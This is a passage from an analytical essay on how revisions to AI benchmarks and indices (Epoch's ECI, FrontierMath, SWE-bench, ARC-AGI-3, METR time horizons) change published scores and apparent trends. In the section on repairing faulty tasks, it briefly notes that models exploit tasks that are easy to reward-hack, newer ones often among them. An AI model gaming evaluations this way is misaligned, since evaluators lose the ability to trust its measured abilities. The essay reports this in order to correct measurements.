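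Adding a benchmark can have the same effect. It changes the estimated abilities of the models tested on it, which changes the estimated difficulty and slope of the other benchmarks those models were tested on. Those changes then shift the estimated abilities of models tested only on the older benchmarks. In the real index, each model's position depends on several scores and the curves don't fit perfectly, so a single result usually matters much less than in this example.

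Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are the most likely to need correcting. Few models have done well on these benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this leads the fit to overestimate their difficulty. If a later model's results lower the difficulty estimate for one of them, the estimated abilities of models that scored only a few percent on it should fall too.

### A scale with no zero

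Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the model predicts the same scores. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. These versions all fit the data equally well, so the index has no natural zero or unit, and someone has to pick them.

Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense questions, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Using other benchmarks as the reference made little difference to their estimates. For the public index, Epoch holds Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

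ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

One unit on the paper's scale thus equals about 24 ECI points, so the paper's estimate of frontier growth, 0.55 units a year, equals about 13 ECI points a year.

The two reference models have fixed scores and came out 413 days apart, so growth between them is 17.7 points a year in every edition, regardless of the benchmark results. If Epoch's estimate of GPT-5 changes, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the scores of the non-reference models change instead. The table shows what would happen if new results raised GPT-5 alone, widening the gap between the reference models by 10%. The starting values are from the paper, except for a hypothetical later model.

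| Model | Ability before | ECI before | Ability after | ECI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 1.60 | 125.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 2.73 | 150 |
| Later model | 3.07 | 160.0 | 3.07 | 157.3 |

Only GPT-5's ability changed, but its published value stays the same. GPT-4's value rises and the later model's falls, the opposite of what happened in METR's revision, and the growth between them shrinks by 9%.

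Epoch also applies the conversion to every plausible set of values from the fit. The reference models therefore have no error bars, and any other model's interval shows only how uncertain its position is relative to them.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and adds that Epoch may revisit the two reference points. Ratios between growth rates within one edition are safer, because moving the zero or changing the unit doesn't affect them. For example, Epoch's evidence of an acceleration in 2024 roughly suggests that growth became twice as fast, and that ratio would stay the same after either change.

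Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering are a more extreme case. Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the main index, re-estimates model abilities from scores in one field, and again sets the same two models at 130 and 150. These indices can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level. But as Epoch warns, they can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering, because the scaling gives both fields the same overall pace.

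### How far have the published values moved?

Epoch has published full tables for two of its analyses, one with data up to December 2025 and one from 1 September 2026.

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.44 | 95.96 | +4.52 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 130.00 | fixed |
| o1 | 142.28 | 142.67 | +0.39 |
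| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.54 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |

In the September table, the gaps between successive leading reasoning models range from 0.3 to 6 points, with a median of about 2. The change for o1 is small by comparison, but the changes for o3-pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are each around half a typical gap, enough to change the order of models with close scores.

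This happened to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. In the December edition, Gemini 3 Pro led the table, two points ahead of GPT-5.2, so by those estimates GPT-5.2 didn't advance the frontier. In the September edition, GPT-5.2 was a quarter of a point ahead and therefore did advance it. The two models' intervals overlapped widely in both editions, so neither ranking deserved much confidence.

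The step from o3-pro to GPT-5 also became larger than the step from o3 to o3-pro. It grew from 1.3 points to 2.5, while the earlier step shrank from 2.0 to 0.5. METR's revision had a similar effect on the releases of 2025.

Over the longer period from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index looks much steadier than METR's, partly because 20 of the roughly 24 points between those models are fixed. The total distance fell by less than 2%, from 24.2 points to 23.8, whereas METR's January revision increased the number of doublings between the same two models by 27%. The 20 fixed points are the distance between the reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rest, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shrank by 9%. The distance from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, which is also not fixed, shrank by 23%.

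The largest changes were in models that score far below the reference models. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a very small model, rose by 11 points. A change in the unit can't be the whole explanation. It would move scores more the further they are from 130, but it would shrink every distance by the same percentage. LLaMA-7B's distance below Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank by 12%, while Llama 2-70B's hardly changed. These models also already had wide intervals, with LLaMA-7B's running from 66 to 101 in December.

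The two tables don't separate the possible causes. For the December analysis, Epoch added models from before 2023 and lowered the minimum number of scores they needed. It found that this barely changed the rankings. Claude 3 Haiku moved from 97th to 102nd, and the third-largest change was a single place. The check covers ranks rather than points, but it suggests that most of the later reshuffling at the top had another cause, such as new benchmark results.

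Epoch may also have changed which results it counts. An early edition listed different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Epoch later began to use each model's best result across settings, according to the news site Aigazine, which is a weak source for this. GPT-5 nano rose from 138.8 in that early edition to 139.8 and then 141.1. That 2.3-point rise could come from selecting better runs as easily as from re-estimating the benchmarks' difficulty.

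### How much depends on the choice of benchmarks?

Ho and colleagues tested this 100 times, each time randomly dropping some benchmarks and refitting the rest. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about real revisions, because random deletion leaves the mix of benchmarks about the same on average, while maintainers choose additions deliberately. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, so its additions will tend to be harder and more like current commercial work. Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks, compared with 38 in the paper.

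The mix of benchmarks affects how models compare because one number can't fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude models relative to Gemini models, even if every score on the existing benchmarks stayed the same.

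The way questions are grouped into benchmarks can also affect the index, because the fit uses each benchmark's overall score rather than results on individual questions. If Epoch split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, those questions would get roughly twice the weight, and models that do well on them would rise in the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to use question-level results, but for many benchmarks those results aren't public.

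### An index that changes its tests

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a simpler measure: a weighted average of scores on component tests. It doesn't estimate how difficult each test is, so a new model can't shift other models' scores by changing those estimates. But some components use Elo ratings, which come from comparing models with one another, so a model's scores on those components can still depend on the other models.

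Most of the large changes come from new versions. Version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks, three of them newly swapped in, according to the news article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights of the rest. Version 4.1.1, an August patch, replaced the models that grade answers and raised scores slightly. Version 4.3 moved to a newer release of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows.

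Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 63. On version 4.3 it scores 51, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both score 53. A chart that joined Opus 5's August score of 63 to Astra's score on version 4.3 would show the frontier falling by ten points, even though Astra scores two points higher than Opus 5 when both are measured on version 4.3.

Mixing versions can also hide progress. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0, the same as Opus 5 on version 4.3. On the ECI, which estimates both models' scores in one fit, Opus 5 is eight points above GPT-5.2.

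Adding 12 points to every score on version 4.3 wouldn't solve the problem, because scores don't all change by the same amount. Suppose a harder test replaces one with a weight of 10%. A model that scored 80% on the old test and 30% on the new one loses five index points, while a model that scored 60% and then 30% loses three, so the two-point gap that the old test created between them disappears.

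Scores from different versions therefore can't go on the same chart unless someone recomputes every model's score on one version, or links the versions through models tested on both. Artificial Analysis recomputes scores for at least the leading older models. Its results for version 4.3 include Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which all came out before that version. But a weighted average needs a score on every component, so a model its developer has withdrawn can't get a proper score on a version with new tests. The ECI can still include such a model because it doesn't need results on every test.

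People who copy the scores have to keep track of the version themselves. Raschka, who includes them in an online gallery of models, records the date of each copy and checks the index version before updating. Mixing versions is a considerable risk, since Opus 5's 12-point fall is twice the gap between first and sixth place on version 4.3.

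## Who gains when faulty tasks are repaired?

Some revisions fix mistakes instead of adding harder tasks. A test may reject correct answers, accept wrong ones or use questions whose answers are in the models' training data. Fixing these faults makes a benchmark more accurate. Some fixes raise scores and others lower them, and few change every model's score by the same amount.

Suppose a share b of the tasks reject every answer, including correct ones, and are otherwise like the rest. Then:

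observed score = (1 − b) × true score

If 20% of the tasks are faulty (b = 0.2), a model that can solve 10% of the tasks scores 8%, and one that can solve 90% scores 72%. Repairing the faulty tasks raises the weaker model's score by 2 points and the stronger model's by 18, so the gap between them widens from 64 points to 80.

Now suppose a share a of the tasks accept every answer, including wrong ones:

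observed score = true score + a × (1 − true score)

With a = 0.2, the same two models score 28% and 92% before repair. Repair now lowers scores, by 18 points for the weaker model and 2 for the stronger, but the gap again widens, from 64 points to 80. If the stronger model is also the newer one, either repair makes the trend look steeper.

Leaked answers, by contrast, help only the models that trained on them. Suppose the answers to a fifth of the tasks have leaked. A newer model solves all of these tasks from memory and 70% of the others, for a score of 76%. An older model, trained before the leak, solves 40% of both kinds. Dropping the leaked tasks lowers the newer model's score to 70%, leaves the older one's at 40% and narrows the gap from 36 points to 30.

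| Fault | Who is misjudged | Who moves after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct answers | Models that can solve the task | All rise, the strongest most |
| Tests accept wrong answers | Models that can't solve the task | All fall, the weakest most |
| Answers leaked into training data | Models that trained on them, often newer ones | Those models fall |
| Tasks are easy to cheat on | Models that find the exploit, often newer ones | Those models fall |

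A single revision can combine several kinds of repair. METR's January revision, for example, dealt with both scoring errors and tasks that were easy to reward-hack, and these repairs would tend to move the newest models' scores in opposite directions.

### FrontierMath before and after its repair

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original, very hard mathematics problems. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, leaving 43, and corrected another twelve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Early human reviews had found errors in only about one problem in 20, as Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports, and a later AI-assisted audit found the rest.

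Scores rose for all systems, while the rankings stayed similar. Digital Applied, a consultancy, gives Tier 4 scores on both versions for two systems, though its figures come partly from a secondary leaderboard. If correct answers had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, b would be 0.38, and the formula would give the predicted scores in the last column.

| System | Old version | New version | Formula's prediction |
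|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 57% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | 77% |

The prediction is close for Google's system but much too low for GPT-5.5. The new scores have margins of error of about seven points either way, so chance could account for some of the difference.

Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise to the repair, which is possible but very unlikely. Epoch scores models on every Tier 4 problem except the two it keeps public, which left 48 problems in the old version and 41 in the new one. GPT-5.5's old score is 17 out of 48. If its other answers stayed the same, only the twelve corrected problems could add to that total, for a maximum of 29. Its new score looks like 29 out of 40. The repair alone could explain this only if GPT-5.5 solved all twelve corrected problems, but it solved at most 59% of the sound ones. A luckier run or different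 settings probably account for part of the increase.

Another weakness in the comparison is that Google's system scored 48% in a run without the computing limits that applied to other models. This may be why the gap between the two systems narrowed from about 12 points to 3, when it should have widened according to the formula.

Progress on FrontierMath is often summarised as a rise from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September 2026. The news site QbitAI gives the first and last figures as the best Tier 4 scores at the time, and OpenAI rounds the last, GPT-6 Astra's, to 98%. But the first two scores come from the old version of the benchmark and the third from the new one. The second row below puts all three on the new version, using the measured score for Google's system and the formula for July 2025.

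| | July 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 5% | 48% | 97.6% |
| On the new version | about 8% | 75.6% | 97.6% |

As reported, the best score rose by about 4 points a month until May and 12 afterwards. On the new version, it rose by about 7 points a month until May and 5 or 6 afterwards, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

This doesn't mean progress slowed, because a model at 75.6% can gain at most 24 points. On the logistic scale, which stretches scores near 100%, the pace after May is 1.8 times the earlier pace, compared with 3.3 times for the reported figures. That result is fragile too, because 97.6% is 40 out of 41 problems and one more failure would lower the pace noticeably. Epoch has since tested a selection of older models on the new version, according to its announcement, reposted in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of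 problems*. Those scores are a better basis for a trend than my adjustment of the July figure.

The log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records earlier changes to the old version too. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens and re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026, it fixed two Tier 4 problems. The first fix was to the grader, so Epoch re-graded old answers and found that only GPT-5 Pro and four variants of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The second fix changed the other problem's wording, so Epoch re-ran every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one GPT-5.2 setting solved it. Those two gained about four points from the two fixes, the other three that had solved the first problem gained two, and every other model gained nothing.

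Weak models gain little from such repairs. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 lost eight of the 48 problems to connection errors and solved one of the other 40. At the same success rate on the lost problems, it would have scored 2.5% instead of 2.1%.

### Why do strict tests reward leaked answers?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. To solve each task, a model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

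OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on engineers' review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct fix doesn't need. For instance, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

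GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, so the slow progress near 80% can't be explained simply by a ceiling of 83.6%, which would be the highest possible score if no model could pass those 82 tasks. On one of the 31 tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter that isn't requested in the problem statement. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

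OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some tasks. This is good evidence that they had seen some of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

Leaked answers help a model more when the tests are strict. A model that has been exposed to the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, while an equally capable model that hasn't may write a correct fix and fail. Suppose two models both pass 400 of the 500 tasks, but one passes none of the 82 flawed tasks and the other passes 31. Removing the flawed tasks turns their tie into an eight-point gap, with the first model at 96% and the second at 88%.

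The audit can't show what a full repair would do, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Those tasks are a good place to look for tests that reject correct answers. Tests that accept wrong answers would mostly be among the tasks o3 passed, which the engineers didn't review.

### Can a model score 80% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Yet the best score on the full public set had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 tasks).

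These two figures can't both be right if no model can pass a "broken" task. The audit included one kind of fault that makes tasks too easy, where the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The table shows the number of broken tasks found in each of the audit's two reviews, one by AI agents supervised by a researcher and the other by software engineers.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
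|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly tests that check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Highest score if no broken task can be passed | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Highest score if only the too-lenient ones can be passed | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Best reported score | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Lenient tests alone therefore can't reconcile the figures. Even if the best model solved every sound task and passed every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed at least 26 other tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 36 that the engineers judged broken.

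If OpenAI is right that about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, probably because many of the faults block only some correct answers. A model can still pass a test that requires a particular function name, for example, by following the project's naming habits or by guessing well. The best model may also have known some of the answers. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro in February, it found fewer and milder signs of leaks than in SWE-bench Verified, but that check doesn't cover models released later.

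The audit may also have labeled some sound tasks as broken. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious, and none of these had "not broken" as its most common verdict. OpenAI doesn't report mixing in unflagged tasks, which would have shown how often the engineers find fault with those too. However, the engineers formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis, and the supervised agents were more lenient than the engineers.

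The effect of a repair is therefore hard to predict. If the maintainers simply dropped the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, the best model's score could be anywhere from 73% to 100%, depending on how many of its 587 passes came from those tasks. The 57-point rise is too large to be explained by the audit's findings, since the tasks were the same at the start and end of the eight months, but the findings do make the exact level of the latest score doubtful.

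### How ARC-AGI-3 got a new leader

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level a model completes by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.37%. In the April version of the paper, Gemini scores 0.40% and Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%.

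In between, ARC Prize had changed the scoring. The human standard for each level had been the second-best person's number of actions. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put that number out of reach, so ARC Prize switched to the median person's number, as it explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It also began giving credit, up to 15%, for beating the human standard.

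Suppose a model takes 100 actions to complete a level. If the second-best person took 20, the model scores 4% under the old rule. If the median person took 28, it scores 7.8% under the new one. The new rule multiplies the score of every model that completed the level by the same amount, up to the cap, so it can't change their order on that level. It can change their overall order if they completed different levels and the human standard moved further on some than on others. Gemini's total rose by 8%, while Opus 4.6's rose by at least 35%, from no more than 0.37%.

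ARC Prize also updated 15 games on the day of the scoring change, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). All 15 are public demonstration games, but the leaderboard uses 55 private ones, so the updates don't explain the new order.

The lead meant very little in either version. A model earns 0.12 percentage points for completing the first level of a single five-level game as efficiently as the human standard, which is more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%.

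### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On GPT-6 Astra's launch day, ARC Prize published two main scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the same model and private games, but with different scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between actions and condense the history when it gets too long. The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, but that matters far less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

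OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

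Whether this counts as repairing a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. OpenAI trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning, so scores from a scaffold that deletes it understate the performance customers get. ARC Prize wants to compare companies under the same conditions and avoid rewarding software written for its games. It found that a specially built scaffold raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, which manages memory in general and contains no strategies for the games. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

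Scores used to measure a trend should come from the same scaffold. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, including one by the news site TNW, which corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. Astra's score is therefore eight times Sol's on the same harness, rather than the almost thirteen times suggested by the mismatched pair. Comparing the two models with the Provider Adapter would require a score for Sol on the private games, but OpenAI's 38.3% is for the easier public ones.

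## When is a break in a trend real?

METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both show faster progress from 2024 onwards. A trend break is a date at which the slope of a trend changes, as it does here. A revision can create, enlarge or hide a break, so it is worth checking how much of a break comes from the revision before explaining it.

### How much does each model move the slope?

Suppose a straight line is fitted to the models' horizons, measured in doublings, against their release dates. A revision then shifts each model i up or down by δᵢ doublings. If xᵢ is the model's release date and x̄ is the average release date, the slope changes by:

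change in slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)δᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

If a revision shifts every model's score by the same amount, the slope of the trend line stays the same. If it shifts later models up more than earlier ones, the line gets steeper. Shifts in models near either end of the period affect the slope much more than shifts in models near the middle.

For the seven models with published horizons on both of METR's suites, the formula gives an increase of 0.55 doublings a year, which matches the earlier calculation that the doubling time fell from 174 to 138 days. The two versions of GPT-4 account for 74% of the increase, because their horizons fell sharply and they were released well before the other models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, but GPT-5 accounts for only 13% of the increase.

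Growth since 2023 therefore looks faster mainly because the 2023 models now look weaker. A trend line fitted to only the five 2025 models gives a doubling time of 122 days on the old suite and 118 on the new one, so the revision hardly changed the estimated pace within that year.

### How a stitched series bends

METR's stitched trend mixes old and new estimates. To see how this can change the trend, suppose five models come out a year apart and their horizons lie exactly on a trend line of 2 doublings a year. The maintainers re-estimate the last three but can no longer run the first two. The table gives each horizon in doublings above or below the middle model's old value.

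| Year | Old estimate | Shift | Stitched series |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | not re-estimated | −4 |
| −1 | −2 | not re-estimated | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.6 | 4.6 |

A line through all five points now has a slope of 2.12, barely more than before. But the slope is 1.7 through the first three points and 2.6 through the last three, so the doubling time seems to drop from about seven months to less than five. Before the revision, it was a steady six months.

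If the maintainers could re-estimate the first two models and the same pattern continued, those models' estimates would shift by −1.8 and −1.2. All five models would then lie on a straight line with a slope of 2.6 doublings a year. Growth would be faster than the old estimates showed but would not be accelerating, so the bend comes from leaving the first two models at their old estimates.

METR's revision has the same features. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old horizons, and the doubling time fell for models since 2023 but not for the whole period. METR also found that a straight line fits the stitched series slightly less well than it fit the old one. An unchanged long-run doubling time is therefore weak evidence that a revision has not changed the trend's shape.

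### Was growth already faster on the old suite?

The recent acceleration in METR's time horizons was already visible before METR revised its task suite. On the old suite, horizons grew by 3.4 doublings a year for models released since 2024, which is 1.8 times the rate of 1.9 over the whole period. On the new suite the ratio is 2.2, so about two-thirds of the gap between the recent and whole-period rates was there before the revision. Using the old suite's estimates, Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024.

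Even the increase from 1.8 to 2.2 depends on which earlier trend is used as the baseline. The long-run rate is based partly on the three models that METR didn't re-estimate, while the trend since 2023 excludes them. Growth since 2024 was faster than the trend since 2023 by 52% on the old suite and 48% on the new one, so the revision didn't enlarge the break by this measure. METR's results support an acceleration, but they give little reason to think it is larger than it looked before January.

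### Which models belong in the line?

Frontier trends usually include only models that beat every earlier one. Seventeen models did so on METR's old suite, compared with 11 on the new one. Leaving out a single model near the start or end of a series can change the trend's slope even if no score changes.

A frontier line can also steepen when no developer has sped up. Suppose one developer gains 8 points a year on an index and another starts lower but gains 15. The frontier rises by 8 points a year until the second developer takes the lead, and by 15 afterwards.

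Totals can also mislead, because their growth can accelerate while each part grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, total growth rises from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold to 6.6-fold over three years.

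The number of releases can matter too. If developers start releasing models more often, the later period gets more points and more weight in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this by preparing its data in four ways:

- It used only models that set a new record.
- It used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- It used the best score available on each day.
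- It drew straight lines between successive records and read off a value for each day.

Its main conclusions held in all four.

### What can a reader check?

Four questions help separate a break in progress from one that the measurement produced:

- Does the break appear on the old version of the test?
- Does it appear among models measured on both versions?
- Does it remain when whole groups of tasks are dropped?
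- Does it appear on measures built from different tasks?

The acceleration in METR's horizons does well on the first three. It appears on the old suite, as described above, and among models with estimates from both suites. From GPT-4 0314 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time was 211 days on the old suite and 174 days on the new one. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it was 115 and 113 days, respectively. When METR left out the very short SWAA tasks, horizons changed by less than 10%, far too little to remove the acceleration.

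The fourth question needs evidence from outside METR.

### The 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index

In its analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points per year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, which it describes as a 90% acceleration. The analysis used 149 models, but only 17 of them set records. Epoch fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point and kept the date that gave the smallest errors.

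Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the one-line and two-line fits using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the frontier models 2,000 times, the two-line fit scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

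This is moderate evidence. Searching thousands of dates makes it easier to find a break by chance than the usual penalties allow for. Also, the resampling varied the models but not the benchmarks, so we can't use it to answer the question about groups of tasks.

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and slightly outside its interval. The dates could still be consistent with Epoch's explanation, because two lines that must meet can't represent a sudden jump, so the fit starts to bend before the jump happens. A jump of about three points in September would be enough to move the estimated break back to April.

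The later report supports this explanation. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and tested how well they predicted scores over the following six months. On the ECI, METR's revised horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, though, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

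The fourth measure, based on the machine learning problems in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of test, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train on the results. They also overlap, since the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. Their agreement is good evidence of faster progress on checkable technical work, but much weaker evidence of faster progress in general.

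The break also remained when Epoch AI re-estimated the trend with data to September 2026. Epoch estimated that the frontier had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. Epoch's two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both came out after the April break, so a new edition changes the estimated speed-up mostly by changing older models' scores. Those scores have the widest intervals. In December, GPT-4's ran from 115 to 133.

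### Did progress at Anthropic double in pace?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported a more recent break. METR staff spent 11 weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. The headline figure, according to The Indian Express, is that Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

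The result depends on which models are counted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices. All of these estimates are above 1, but 1.1 would be a very small acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right and the scores just before October 2025 were too low, the earlier trend line would be too shallow and the later one too steep, so part of the acceleration would be a measurement error.

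Some of the newest models in the analysis are unreleased, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to the newsletter thezvi. The internal models make it harder to argue that capabilities jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at an unchanged pace, though the public models alone still allow that reading.

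Including unreleased models makes sense when measuring how fast a company is progressing, but their dates have to be comparable with those of older models. Training normally ends some time before release, so dating older models by release and newer ones by the end of training would make the recent trend look too steep. If a year's progress appeared to take nine months, for example, it would look a third faster.

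Outsiders can't run most of the four checks on this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to The Indian Express. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

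The public evidence doesn't clearly show the same break. Epoch describes the ECI frontier as rising linearly from September 2024 to September 2026, with no second acceleration in late 2025. But Epoch tracks the best public models from any company, so Anthropic could have sped up a great deal while the public frontier kept its pace. METR's access to internal scores is a good reason to take its estimate seriously, but for now I would put more weight on its range of 1.3 to 3 than on 1.9.

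### What did the revision do to forecasts?

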